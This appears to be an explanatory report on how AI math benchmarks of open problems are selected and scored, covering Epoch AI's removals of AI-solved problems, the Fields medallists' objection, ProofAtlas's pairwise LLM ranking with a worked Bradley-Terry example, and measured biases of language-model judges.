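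For the dataset of 890 conjectures from recent papers, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, scored each conjecture for interest and tractability. The tractability scale ran from problems an expert could settle in an afternoon to problems that would need a fundamentally new idea. The scores helped the researchers remove vague conjectures and restatements of famous ones. GPT-5-mini tended to rate conjectures in representation theory as interesting and tractable, and those in algebraic topology as interesting but hard. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected the conjectures or the model's biases. They then had GPT-5.4 attempt the 20 conjectures rated most tractable, and it produced claimed solutions to six. Even if all six are correct, the 30% success rate applies only to problems that another model had rated as easy.

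### Importance scores in OpenFrontiers

The curators of OpenFrontiers scored the importance of the 200 problems in the benchmark, but not of the 12,151 records in the larger corpus. The scale runs from 1 to 5, where 1 is a problem with no discernible research motivation, 3 is a specialized research question with a traceable source, and 5 is a recognized central conjecture. No problem in the benchmark scored below 3. Yao and colleagues state that the scores are the curators' judgements, not an expert consensus or a prediction of which problems models will solve.

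Yao and colleagues used the scores only to choose the 50 problems on which they tested the seven agents. A problem normally needed a score of at least 4, but one with a score of 3 could enter if humans had solved it recently and its Lean statement had passed both reviews. They then ranked the remaining problems by points. A score of 5 added two points and a score of 3 subtracted one. A complete Lean proof of the solution also added two points, as did a solution from July 2026 or later. Finally, a program picked problems from the top of this ranking, with limits on how many could come from one source, one field or one company's models.

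Many of the 50 problems are included partly because their solutions are recent and easy to verify, which suits a test of whether agents can rediscover known results. The set is therefore not simply the 50 most important problems. Every solved problem counts the same in the final score, regardless of its importance.

### How the mix of problems changes a score

All these choices affect the share of easy problems in a benchmark, which can change an AI system's score even if the system stays the same. Suppose solver A solves half of all easy problems and no hard ones. It scores 10% on a benchmark with 20 easy and 80 hard problems, and 40% on one with 80 easy and 20 hard problems. The ranking of solvers can change too. If solver B solves 20% of the easy problems and 15% of the hard ones, it scores 16% on the first benchmark and 19% on the second, so it ranks above A on the first and below A on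 the second.

| Benchmark of 100 problems | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy, 80 hard | 10 + 0 = 10% | 4 + 12 = 16% |
| 80 easy, 20 hard | 40 + 0 = 40% | 16 + 3 = 19% |

B scores higher on the first benchmark and A on the second, so the mix of problems can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Neither benchmark is wrong, but someone who sees only the totals cannot know which system is better at hard problems.

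Real differences can be even larger. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of the OEIS conjectures but none of Bloom's 68 problems, although it had a bigger budget per problem for Bloom's.

The OpenFrontiers results show the same effect within one benchmark. Three of the 40 solved problems had an importance score of 3 and had entered through the exception for recent human solutions. The solution to each was a short construction. In the runs without the live web, where every problem received 28 attempts, these three problems accounted for 44 of the agents' 53 successes. The agents succeeded in 52% of attempts on the three (44 of 84) and 0.9% of attempts on the other 37 (9 of 1,036). Yao and colleagues had a reason to admit problems that humans had solved, since no tested model's developer had produced the solutions. But leaving out these three problems would have reduced the number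 of successes from 53 to 9.

Reporting results separately for each tier of difficulty or importance makes this easier to see. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores. It instead encourages people to say, for example, that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but none yet whose solution would be a major advance. Such statements are only as reliable as the tiers, so the tiers should not change after an AI system succeeds.

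### Problems removed after AI had solved them

Epoch AI has removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems because they were not notable enough. On 5 March 2026 it removed one, which its change log does not name, after concluding that no solution would be publishable on its own. According to the log, the problem's page has an AI-generated solution and further work on it by humans. On 31 July it removed the other, a problem about hypergraphs that AI had also solved.

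A hypergraph is a set of points and a collection of groups of those points. For a given number n, the problem is to find a hypergraph with as many points as possible, all of them in at least one group, such that no choice of groups covers more than n points exactly once. For n = 2, three points a, b and c with the groups {a, c} and {b, c} meet this condition. Either group alone covers two points exactly once. Both together cover a and b once but c twice, so again only two points are covered exactly once. Mathematicians had a construction for every n, and the task was to improve on it by a constant factor.

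The problem came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, and Brian contributed it to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* records his estimates that 5–10 mathematicians had made a serious attempt and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. He rated the problem moderately interesting and expected that a standard specialty journal would publish a solution.

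Kevin Barreto and Liam Price then obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed it, called it exciting, and planned to write it up for publication. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a public code repository, contains a formal version of the solution. Epoch AI announced in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that this was the first problem in the benchmark that AI had solved, and noted that Brian's plan to publish matched his prediction. The problem removed on 5 March evidently did not count. By the end of July, Epoch AI had decided that "in hindsight" the hypergraph problem did not meet its minimum standard either.

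There is a good case for such corrections, because a benchmark of notable problems becomes less useful if it contains trivial ones. Epoch AI recorded both decisions publicly. Mathematicians also revise their judgments of difficulty after seeing solutions. Bloom warned in his commentary that if a problem's solution proved simpler than expected, he might have to lower his opinion of its difficulty, "if not officially".

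Epoch AI had described the pilot as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. In a preregistration, researchers commit to a standard before they see the results, so that they cannot adjust it to fit them. But the standard changed. In the pilot, the lowest rating meant a result of moderate interest within a subfield. The later definition requires a problem to be at least ten years old, so a conjecture from 2019 does not qualify in 2026. Epoch AI did not give the problem's age as its reason, but the problem would have failed the new rule even if nobody had solved it.

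AI had solved both of the problems that Epoch AI removed for low notability. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the July removal came while the benchmark was expanding to 50 problems, so it may have been part of a general review. But almost any problem looks easier once the solution is known. If evaluators reconsider only the problems that AI has solved, they will tend to remove successes and keep equally minor unsolved problems, which makes AI look weaker than it is.

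The March removal is easier to defend because it came early and used a simple test: whether a solution would be publishable. In July, Epoch AI removed a problem after announcing its solution as a milestone, even though the contributor had vouched for the problem both before and after it was solved. A fairer procedure would have editors review solved and unsolved problems together, ideally without knowing which are which, and would report the number of AI solutions both with and without the removed problems.

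### The Fields medallists' objection

More important problems make a benchmark more meaningful, but some mathematicians object to using such problems as benchmarks at all. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they call AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

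The declaration's signers argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding, though they do not dispute that AI can solve major open problems. Famous problems used to be good milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. According to *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), the declaration also warns that producing true and false statements ever faster may destroy the fertile ground in which new ideas grow.

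One of the signers, Stanislav Smirnov, explains the concern in *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. He understands why companies test their models on mathematics, since the models are now so strong that suitable tests are hard to find. But he says these tests tend to produce long proofs of famous conjectures, and the ideas people might have found along the way may matter more. He compares AI to an excavator at an archaeological site, which digs faster than workers with hand tools but may destroy what they would have preserved.

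Even unsuccessful attempts can be valuable. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed but learned a lot, including a pattern in the successive differences of nth powers that he found by experiment. A benchmark records whether someone solved the problem, so it doesn't capture what people learn from failed attempts.

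Even if the objection is right, the scores still measure how often a system finds a correct proof, which is worth knowing. Tao had asked for evidence from controlled conditions, which FrontierMath Erdős was designed to provide. But the objection creates a dilemma for anyone choosing problems. Evaluators could leave famous problems to mathematicians, as Gemini's instructions did for the OEIS set, but then success would mean less. If they choose the problems that mathematicians care about most, they give companies a reason to solve those problems quickly, whether or not anyone learns much from the solutions. Bloom sees a benefit in this influence, because a well-chosen list can direct AI towards questions that interest mathematicians.

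The benchmark's editors agree with the signers that a count of solved problems is a poor measure of mathematical progress. In Epoch AI's commentary, Bloom writes that no number or set of numbers will capture how well AI has done. He urges readers to study the solutions and ask whether the methods are new, solve other problems, and change how people understand a field. The answers may take years or decades to emerge. Litt similarly argues that when the goal is to beat a record, experts can tell only afterwards whether a system used a new idea or merely applied more computing power to an old one.

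Adamczewski and Bloom add that their benchmark of 68 conjectures measures the ability to solve problems, not the ability to find them, although finding the right question is the harder part in much of mathematics. Erdős, for example, was famous for the questions he posed as well as for his theorems.

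## Turning pairwise judgements by language models into a ranking

Epoch AI's editors sorted 50 problems into four tiers. A full ranking needs finer distinctions, because it places every problem above or below every other. ProofAtlas, which lists 500 open problems, ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs. Its edition of 6 October 2026 illustrates how the method works and how much the ranking depends on choices that readers can't see.

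### How ProofAtlas ranks problems

ProofAtlas is a website where AI agents work on mathematics and publish papers and Lean proofs. It credits all nine results on its home page to Lech Mazur.

The ranking starts from a pool of 1,273 problems, which the models compare by importance. ProofAtlas lists six components of importance: how significant a resolution would be, how central the problem is within its field, how far it reaches into other fields, its scholarly and historical fame, its broader recognition, and its scientific or practical impact. A "reliability-weighted model" then combines the verdicts into one ranking, giving some model families slightly more weight than others.

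The site describes the result as a model-based assessment of importance and states that it is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast of which problems will be solved next. Other evidence suggests that importance would be a poor basis for such a forecast. djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers, and found that AI has solved them at roughly the same rate regardless of rank. Since May 2026, AI has solved problems ranked 31–100 at a rate equivalent to 62% a year, and those ranked 101–300 at 60%. The rate was 95% for the top ten and 38% for ranks 11–30, but these figures are based on only five and four solutions, respectively.

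ProofAtlas publishes the size of the pool, the six considerations, the weights of the model families and the number of resampled fits used to calculate its rank ranges. Individual entries show how many comparisons included the problem, where that figure is available, and anyone can download the ranking. But the site's method note does not include the formula, the wording of the question the models answered, the rule for choosing pairs, or how the 1,273 problems entered the pool.

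The choice of pool strongly affects which problems make the top 500, because 39% of the problems in the pool did and no problem outside it could. The pool's composition also affects the balance between fields. Number theory and arithmetic geometry account for 117 of the 500 problems (about 23%), geometry and topology for 73, and theoretical computer science for 57. The judges showed no preference for number theory if it had the same share of the pool, but a strong one if its share was only 10%.

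Some entries overlap. ProofAtlas gives a subproblem or a generalization its own rank if it has independent mathematical standing, and it groups narrowly related questions into problem families. One family, on separations between classical complexity classes, has five entries, and another, on elliptic curves and congruent numbers, has three. The site checks for crowding, partly by keeping only the highest-ranked member of each family, but family membership does not change a problem's score, and no family has a quota. A count of how many top-500 problems AI has solved may therefore include the same idea more than once.

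### Why judges compare pairs

A simpler method would be to have a model rate each problem's importance out of ten. This would take only 1,273 answers, but would leave an average of 127 problems tied at each mark. The model would also have to apply the same standard from the first answer to the last. Models may also use the scale differently. If one gives most well-known conjectures an 8 or a 9 and another rarely goes above 7, averaging their marks mixes two scales.

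A judge doesn't need a fixed scale to say which of two problems matters more. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, note that language models give more stable judgements when they compare two answers than when they grade each one separately. Their paper is about ranking language models by the quality of their answers, so the advantage may be larger or smaller when models compare the importance of mathematical problems.

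Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. A slight preference and an overwhelming one both count as one win, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by collecting more judgements and seeing how often those judgements disagree.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The easiest way to turn comparisons into a ranking is to count wins. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks texts by Copeland counting, in which an item's position depends on how many others it beats. This works well when every item is compared with every other. But if one problem has been compared mostly with famous conjectures and another mostly with obscure ones, the same number of wins means something different for each.

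The Bradley-Terry model, the standard method for turning pairwise judgements into a ranking, takes the strength of each item's opponents into account. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s to rate tournament players. Chess ratings use essentially the same formula. ProofAtlas may use this model, a variant of it, or another method.

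The model gives each problem i a score s_i. The probability that a judge prefers problem i to problem j is

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s_i) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Two problems with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring problem a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 an 88% chance, and a gap of 3 a 95% chance.

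In practice nobody knows the scores in advance, so a program works backwards from the verdicts. It looks for the scores that would have made the observed verdicts most probable. If w_ij is the number of times problem i beat problem j, the program maximizes the log-likelihood

L(s) = Σ w_ij × [s_i − ln(exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))]

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different problems. The expression in square brackets is the logarithm of P(i beats j). L is therefore negative, and it gets closer to zero as the scores fit the verdicts better.

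Suppose judges prefer problem A to problem B in eight of ten comparisons, and B to C in seven of ten. If all three problems had the same score, each verdict would have a probability of one half, and L would be 20 × ln 0.5, or about −13.9. The best-fitting scores raise L to about −11.1. They give A an 80% chance of beating B, which requires a gap of ln(8/2), or about 1.39, between their scores, and B a 70% chance of beating C, which requires a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

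The gaps add up, so A's score is about 2.23 higher than C's. Under the model, the odds that A beats C are 4 × 7/3 = 28/3, which is a probability of 28/31, or about 90%. The program can estimate this even though no judge has compared A with C, which makes the method practical for long lists.

With 1,273 problems, no one can work out the scores by hand. A common procedure uses the strengths p_i = exp(s_i) and goes as follows:

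1. Give every problem a strength of 1.
2. For each pair that the judges compared, divide the number of comparisons by the sum of the two current strengths. Then give each problem a new strength, which is its total number of wins divided by the sum of these figures over all its opponents.
3. Multiply all the strengths by a common factor so that their geometric mean is 1. This changes no prediction, because only the ratios between strengths matter.
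4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths barely change, then take the logarithm of each strength to get the scores.

In the example, A has 8 wins, B has 9 (two against A and seven against C), and C has 3. The first round gives A a strength of 8 / (10/2) = 1.6, B a strength of 9 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 0.9, and C a strength of 3 / (10/2) = 0.6. With these strengths, A's chance of beating B is 1.6 / 2.5, or 64%. It rises to 70% after the second round and 74% after the third, and settles at 80%. The final strengths are in the ratio 28 to 7 to 3, and with them each problem's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is the condition for the maximum.

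### What the model assumes

The model's central assumption is that a single scale explains all the comparisons. Suppose the judges in the example now compare A and C ten times, and each problem wins five. The model had predicted about nine wins for A. With all 30 verdicts, the best fit gives A a 63% chance of beating B, B a 53% chance of beating C, and A a 67% chance of beating C. The judges actually chose the first problem in these pairs 80%, 70% and 50% of the time, so the fit is now off by about 17 percentage points for every pair.

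The program still produces a ranking of A, B and C. Someone who sees only the ranking would not know that the judges' verdicts don't fit on one scale. An evaluator has to compare the predicted win rates with the observed ones to find this out.

The ranking model also treats the judgements as independent. Language models may violate this assumption more than people do, because an evaluator can ask the same model the same question many times. If a language model prefers A in all ten runs, the fit counts ten wins, even though the last nine may have added little information. Different language models can also make the same mistake if their training text overlaps heavily. Many comparisons can therefore make a ranking look better supported than it is.

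The standard model also assumes that all judges are equally reliable. Xu and colleagues show that when they aren't, the estimated scores can be biased, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. More data still shrinks the apparent margin of error, so a biased ranking looks increasingly precise.

The comparisons also have to connect all the problems. If judges compared number theory problems only with each other, and topology problems only with each other, there would be no data on how the two groups compare. An analyst could raise every topology score by 10 without making the fit any worse. A few comparisons between the groups would solve this, but the relative position of hundreds of problems would then depend on those few verdicts.

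Finally, the best-fitting scores are finite only if there are some upsets, meaning comparisons that the lower-scoring problem wins. If A beats B ten times out of ten, the log-likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows, because a gap of 5 gives A a 99.3% chance of winning and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. The same thing happens if the problems split into two groups and no problem in the lower group ever beats one in the upper group.

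Analysts can prevent this by adding a small number of imaginary wins to each side. With half a win added, the result becomes 10.5 to 0.5 and the gap is ln 21, or about 3.0. With a tenth of a win, the gap is ln 101, or about 4.6. The data cannot show which amount is right. The choice matters most at the top of a list, where a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis might win every comparison. It would still rank first, but its lead would depend on the amount the analyst added.

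### Choosing which pairs to compare

The 1,273 problems in the ProofAtlas pool form 809,628 pairs. Judging each pair ten times would take about 8.1 million answers, which would cost about $81,000 even at one cent per answer. The order of the two problems can affect a model's answer, and asking every question in both orders would double both the number of answers and the cost.

Far fewer pairs are enough to connect the problems. A chain that compares each problem only with the next needs 1,272 comparisons, but it is a poor design because errors accumulate along it. The estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of all the gaps in between, each with its own error. A single wrong verdict in the middle would also shift all the problems on one side relative to those on the other.

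Another option is a sorting algorithm such as merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. It could order 1,273 problems with at most 11,956 comparisons, but it treats every answer as final, so one mistake can put a problem far from where it belongs. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models* tested six models on five types of text and concluded that pairwise comparison by language models scales poorly, which gives some reason for concern about such mistakes.

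Random pairing avoids the worst of these weaknesses. If each problem is compared with 20 others chosen at random, there are 12,730 pairs, about 1.6% of the total, and the comparisons will almost certainly connect the whole pool. However, many of them will reveal little. Two problems picked at random are about 425 places apart on average, and the evaluator learns almost nothing when the judge prefers a famous conjecture to a minor one.

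In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one verdict provides about the gap between two problems is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first problem wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 for a pair in which one side wins 99% of the time, so one comparison of the first kind provides about as much information as 25 of the second.

An adaptive design starts with random pairs, fits the model, and then selects pairs whose order is still uncertain. After the judges compare those pairs, it refits the model and selects new ones. *pairwiseLLM*, a software package for evaluating writing, can choose pairs this way. Someone compiling a top 500 could also concentrate comparisons on problems near the cutoff, where a small change in score decides whether a problem makes the list.

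Adaptive selection can prolong early errors. If the first few verdicts wrongly put an important problem near the bottom, the program will at first compare it mostly with minor problems, and may need many more comparisons to correct the error. Including some random pairs in every round would help. Adaptive selection also needs a separate justification for its margins of error. Xu and colleagues derive theirs for a random design, in which every combination of two items and a judge has some chance of being drawn. A program that picks each pair based on earlier answers doesn't meet that condition.

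ProofAtlas does not say in its method note whether it chose pairs at random, adaptively or in some other way. If the comparison counts are much higher for problems near rank 500 than for the rest, that would suggest an adaptive design. Any rank based on very few comparisons deserves less trust.

### What a score means

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. Analysts usually set the average to zero, so a problem with a negative score is below the average of its pool. It could still be important if the pool contains mainly famous problems.

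The scale isn't always fixed either. Xu and colleagues add a factor for each judge to the model, which measures how strongly the judge responds to a gap between two scores. The predictions would stay the same if all the scores were doubled and all these factors halved, so Xu and colleagues have to fix both the average score and the overall size of the factors by convention.

The gap between two problems' scores reflects how often judges are expected to choose one over the other. The gap of ln 4 between A and B means that judges are expected to choose A four times out of five, not that A is four times as important as B. Suppose A is a conjecture about all whole numbers and B is the same conjecture without one minor case. Almost every judge would choose A, because a proof of A would also prove B, so their scores would be far apart even if hardly anything in mathematics depended on the missing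 case. A problem from a distant field might be far more important than B, but if half the judges failed to recognize this, its score would equal B's.

Consistent verdicts do not show that the ranking is right, either. Xu and colleagues estimate a factor for each judge that shows how clearly the judge distinguishes between items on the fitted scale, but they caution that this factor does not measure objective correctness. If every judge overrated the same well-known problem, the statistical model could fit their verdicts perfectly and still rank that problem too high.

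The lack of a unit matters in practice when someone uses the scores as weights. Suppose one AI system solves A, and another solves B and C. If C's score is set to 0, A's is 2.23 and B's is 0.85, so the first system leads. If the analyst adds 5 to every score, which changes nothing in the model, the second system leads by 10.85 to 7.23. Using the strengths instead puts the first system ahead by 28 to 10, and awarding three points for first place, two for second and one for third gives a tie. The comparisons between A, B and C can't show which of these results is right.

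Ranks are similarly limited, because they show the order of the problems but not the distances between them, and they depend on the pool. If ProofAtlas added 50 problems that ranked above all the existing ones, every existing entry would drop 50 places, and the last 50 would leave the list although nothing about them had changed. ProofAtlas recomputed the scores for its current pool of 1,273 problems, so a problem may rise or fall between editions because of new entries as well as new judgements. Keeping a few problems' scores fixed as reference points would make editions easier to compare, though someone would have to choose those problems and decide how far apart their scores should be.

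### Six considerations in one verdict

The six considerations often conflict. The Collatz conjecture, which is in the top 500, says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep applying one rule, halving it if it is even and tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, you always reach 1. Many people outside mathematics have heard of it, but little else in mathematics depends on it. Other problems on the list are central to a research field but almost unknown outside it. To choose between one problem of each kind, a judge has to weigh fame against centrality.

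Suppose problem X is famous but isolated, and problem Y is technical but central to its field. The marks out of ten below are invented, and both sets of weights at the bottom are reasonable.

| Consideration | Problem X | Problem Y |
|---|---|---|
| Significance of a resolution | 6 | 8 |
| Centrality within its field | 3 | 9 |
| Reach across fields | 4 | 6 |
| Scholarly and historical fame | 9 | 6 |
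| Broader recognition | 10 | 1 |
| Scientific or practical impact | 2 | 2 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **5.7** | **5.3** |
| **Average if the first three count double** | **5.2** | **6.1** |

X is more important if all the considerations have equal weight, but Y is more important if the first three count double, on the grounds that they matter most to mathematics itself. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and a reader who sees only the verdict "X" or "Y" can't tell which weights the judge used.

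Equal weights would give fame a third of the total, because two of the six considerations concern it. If importance means how much a solution would matter to mathematics, recognition by the wider public should probably count for very little. Language models may also favour famous problems regardless of their instructions, since these problems appear far more often in their training text.

Combining the verdicts hides the trade-offs further. Suppose half the judges weight the considerations equally and choose X, while the other half emphasize the first three and choose Y. The model gives X and Y the same score, as it would for two problems so similar that the judges choose between them at random. The equal scores therefore don't show whether the judges disagree about what makes a problem important or agree that the two problems are about equally important. A single judge may also change its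 weights from one pair to the next, which can produce a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

A ranking based on one measure avoids these hidden trade-offs. Readers of djbinder's ranking, for example, know exactly what it measures and can repeat the count. But the count measures attention. It undervalues important problems that few people study, perhaps because nobody knows how to approach them, and it can rank a fashionable problem high even if little depends on it.

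A ranking by language models could keep its breadth and still show the trade-offs if the judges answered a separate question for each consideration. The site could then publish six rankings and the weights it used to combine them, and readers who cared only about mathematics could leave out broader recognition. This would require six times as many answers. Each set of scores would also have its own spread, which would depend on how much the judges agreed. If they agreed almost completely about fame but often disagreed about centrality, the fame scores would be much further apart, and fame would dominate the total even with equal weights. The analyst would have to put the six sets on a common scale before combining them, for example by giving them all the same standard deviation. That is also a choice about how much each consideration should count, but readers could see it and test how a different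 choice changes the ranking.

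## Errors in the individual comparisons

The accuracy of a fitted ranking depends on the accuracy of the individual comparisons. A language model's choice between two problems may depend on the order and length of their descriptions, a famous name or a single word in the question, as well as on which problem matters more.

Researchers have measured these errors mostly on chatbot answers, summaries and factual questions. The closest experiments in mathematics used contest problems and theorems that already have proofs. Judges in these studies never had to say which of two open problems matters more, so the reported percentages may not apply to rankings like ProofAtlas's.

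### Order of presentation

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Suppose problem A's true score is 0.2 above problem B's, so an unbiased judge would choose A 55% of the time. If a biased judge effectively adds 1.0 to the score of whichever problem appears first, it chooses A 77% of the time when A appears first (a gap of 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2) but only 31% of the time when A appears second (a gap of 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8).

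Asking the question in both orders and averaging the results gives 54%, close to the true 55%. In this example, keeping only the pairs with the same winner in both orders would discard about 60% of all pairs and make the gap look twice as large as it is. An analyst can also add the first-position advantage to the Bradley-Terry model as an extra unknown and estimate it together with the scores. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting position bias in LLM judges, traces this approach to work from the 1970s.

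| Method | Estimated gap between A and B (true gap 0.2) |
|---|---|
| Always show A first | 1.2 |
| Always show A second | −0.8 |
| Average the win rates from both orders | 0.16 |
| Keep only pairs with the same winner in both orders | 0.4 |
| Estimate the first-position advantage separately | 0.2 |

Real biases can be this large. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The position the judges favoured depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often chose the summary next to the article.

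The bias also varies between models. *BayesJudge* (2026), another study of summaries, found 908 pairs on which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of these pairs, and the summary shown first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and only a slight preference for the second position. The difference between this model and DeepSeek-V3.1 may come partly from the different tasks, but it suggests that evaluators should not reuse a correction from one version of a model for the next.

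Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they see little difference in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that position bias is strongest when the gap in quality is small. This is a problem for adaptive designs, which mostly compare closely matched problems.

Another remedy is to let judges call a pair equal. Zarei and colleagues combined an "Equal" option with a prompt to reflect before choosing, and the share of pairs judged differently in the two orders fell by 44–65%. However, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that allowing ties increased position bias when older OpenAI models judged chatbot answers. Judging each pair in both orders is safer because it at least reveals how large the bias is.

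### Length and polish

Longer descriptions tend to win comparisons. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner. That share fell to 57% when the researchers limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Some of the longer summaries' original wins may have been correct, since a longer summary can contain more useful information.

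A smooth style may also help a problem win comparisons. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning words the model can easily predict. A problem description that reads like an encyclopedia article could therefore beat a terse one from a workshop list, even if the terse one describes a more important problem. Each ProofAtlas entry has an exact statement and an explanation of why the problem matters, but the site's method note doesn't specify which text the judges saw. If they saw the explanation, a persuasive one could have raised a problem's rank.

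Length and familiarity can also be real signs of significance. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied which of Mathlib's theorems mathematicians single out, for example by including them in lists of famous results. In about 70% of pairs from the same subfield, a language model predicted the listed theorem's statement more easily than the unlisted one's. Theorems with names, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, had longer formal statements than unnamed ones in about 65% of pairs. A judge relying on these cues would often be right, which makes the bias hard to spot.

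Unlike the length of a formal statement, which is a property of the theorem, the length of a description depends on who wrote it. Evaluators can reduce the writer's influence by using the same format and word limit for every description. They could also test how much the verdict depends on the wording by repeating the comparison with several independently written descriptions of each problem.

### Famous names

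How famous a model judges something to be depends largely on how often its name appeared in the training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this with OLMo, a family of models whose entire training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 names of people, places, organizations, artworks and products appeared in that text. Then they had OLMo compare the names in pairs by popularity and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The larger OLMo model's scores from these comparisons had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the counts, compared with 0.75 when it rated each name separately. Pairwise comparison therefore does not protect a ranking from the influence of fame, and may even strengthen that influence.

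OLMo was answering a question about popularity, so its reliance on familiarity was reasonable. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions for which fame should not matter, such as which of two rivers is longer. The larger item was the more famous one in exactly half the pairs. The models were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was more famous. The order of the two names had a stronger effect, but fame influenced models of every size.

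The models often had the knowledge they needed. When Lehmann and colleagues asked for each river's length separately, the answers gave the right order more often than the direct comparisons did. The models used those numbers more when they were made to reason step by step. No such number exists for the importance of an open problem, so a judge may have less to counter a bias toward famous names.

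Names can also affect judgements of quality. *Prestige over merit* (2025) audited language models as peer reviewers by giving them identical manuscripts with different author details. In every field, the models gave lower quality scores to manuscripts attributed to authors from less prestigious institutions. A conjecture named after a famous mathematician might have a similar advantage.

Gangloff's experiment provides the best evidence on the other side, because it hid the theorems' names. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, was given only the formal statements and rated from 0 to 9 how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. It still rated theorems from curated lists above unlisted ones in 81% of pairs, and theorems that have names above those that don't in 77%. It also did better on papers that appeared after its release than on older ones, which suggests its ratings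 didn't rely only on memorized papers.

Gangloff attributes part of the model's success to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. This knowledge may help less with open problems, especially new ones. The model was also much worse at telling a real theorem from close variants. When Gangloff mixed real theorems with specialized, weakened or generalized versions, excluding trivial ones, the model picked the real theorem in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random guessing. ProofAtlas faces a similar difficulty when it ranks subproblems and generalizations separately.

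### The wording of the criterion

The ProofAtlas criterion includes scholarly fame and broader recognition, so some of the influence of fame is intentional. But small changes in wording can also affect the verdicts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes tests with mathematical comparisons in which the words "more", "less" and "equal" biased models towards the corresponding answer, although the questions were logically equivalent. A judge that picks problem A when asked which of two problems matters more should pick problem B when asked which matters less. Asking both questions equally often would reveal the effect and partly cancel it out.

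Order can affect ratings even when judges rate problems one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges who choose a score from a list are influenced by the order of the scores. The remedy is to vary the order so that every score appears equally often in every position. An evaluator could vary the order of the six considerations in the definition of importance in the same way.

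### Interest and difficulty in *A Matter of Interest*

A judge may also respond to a different quality from the one they were asked about. Mishra, Machino and colleagues studied this in *A Matter of Interest* (2025) by comparing people's and language models' ratings of how interesting and how difficult mathematics problems are.

In the main experiment, 63 crowdworkers with college-level experience of mathematics each rated ten of 18 problems on a scale from 0 to 100, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. Most of the problems were taken or adapted from American school contests. One was the sum 28 + 13, which helped to identify careless raters. In a separate survey, 48 participants in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated olympiad problems and explained what makes a problem interesting. The simplicity and elegance of the problem's statement was among the most common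 reasons they gave. The researchers gave the same tasks to 12 models from five families and usually collected 20 answers per problem from each model.

The models agreed fairly well with the crowdworkers on which problems were interesting. The R² between their mean ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models, where 1 would mean that one set of ratings perfectly predicts the other. When the researchers split the crowdworkers into two random groups, the R² between the groups was 0.72, so the best models matched the average opinion about as well as other people did. But the comparison used only 18 problems, and it takes little judgement to rate a problem like 28 + 13 as uninteresting.

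The agreement also didn't extend to a new kind of problem, contest-style problems written by language models. On these, even the best-matching model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at only 0.34 (an R² of 0.11).

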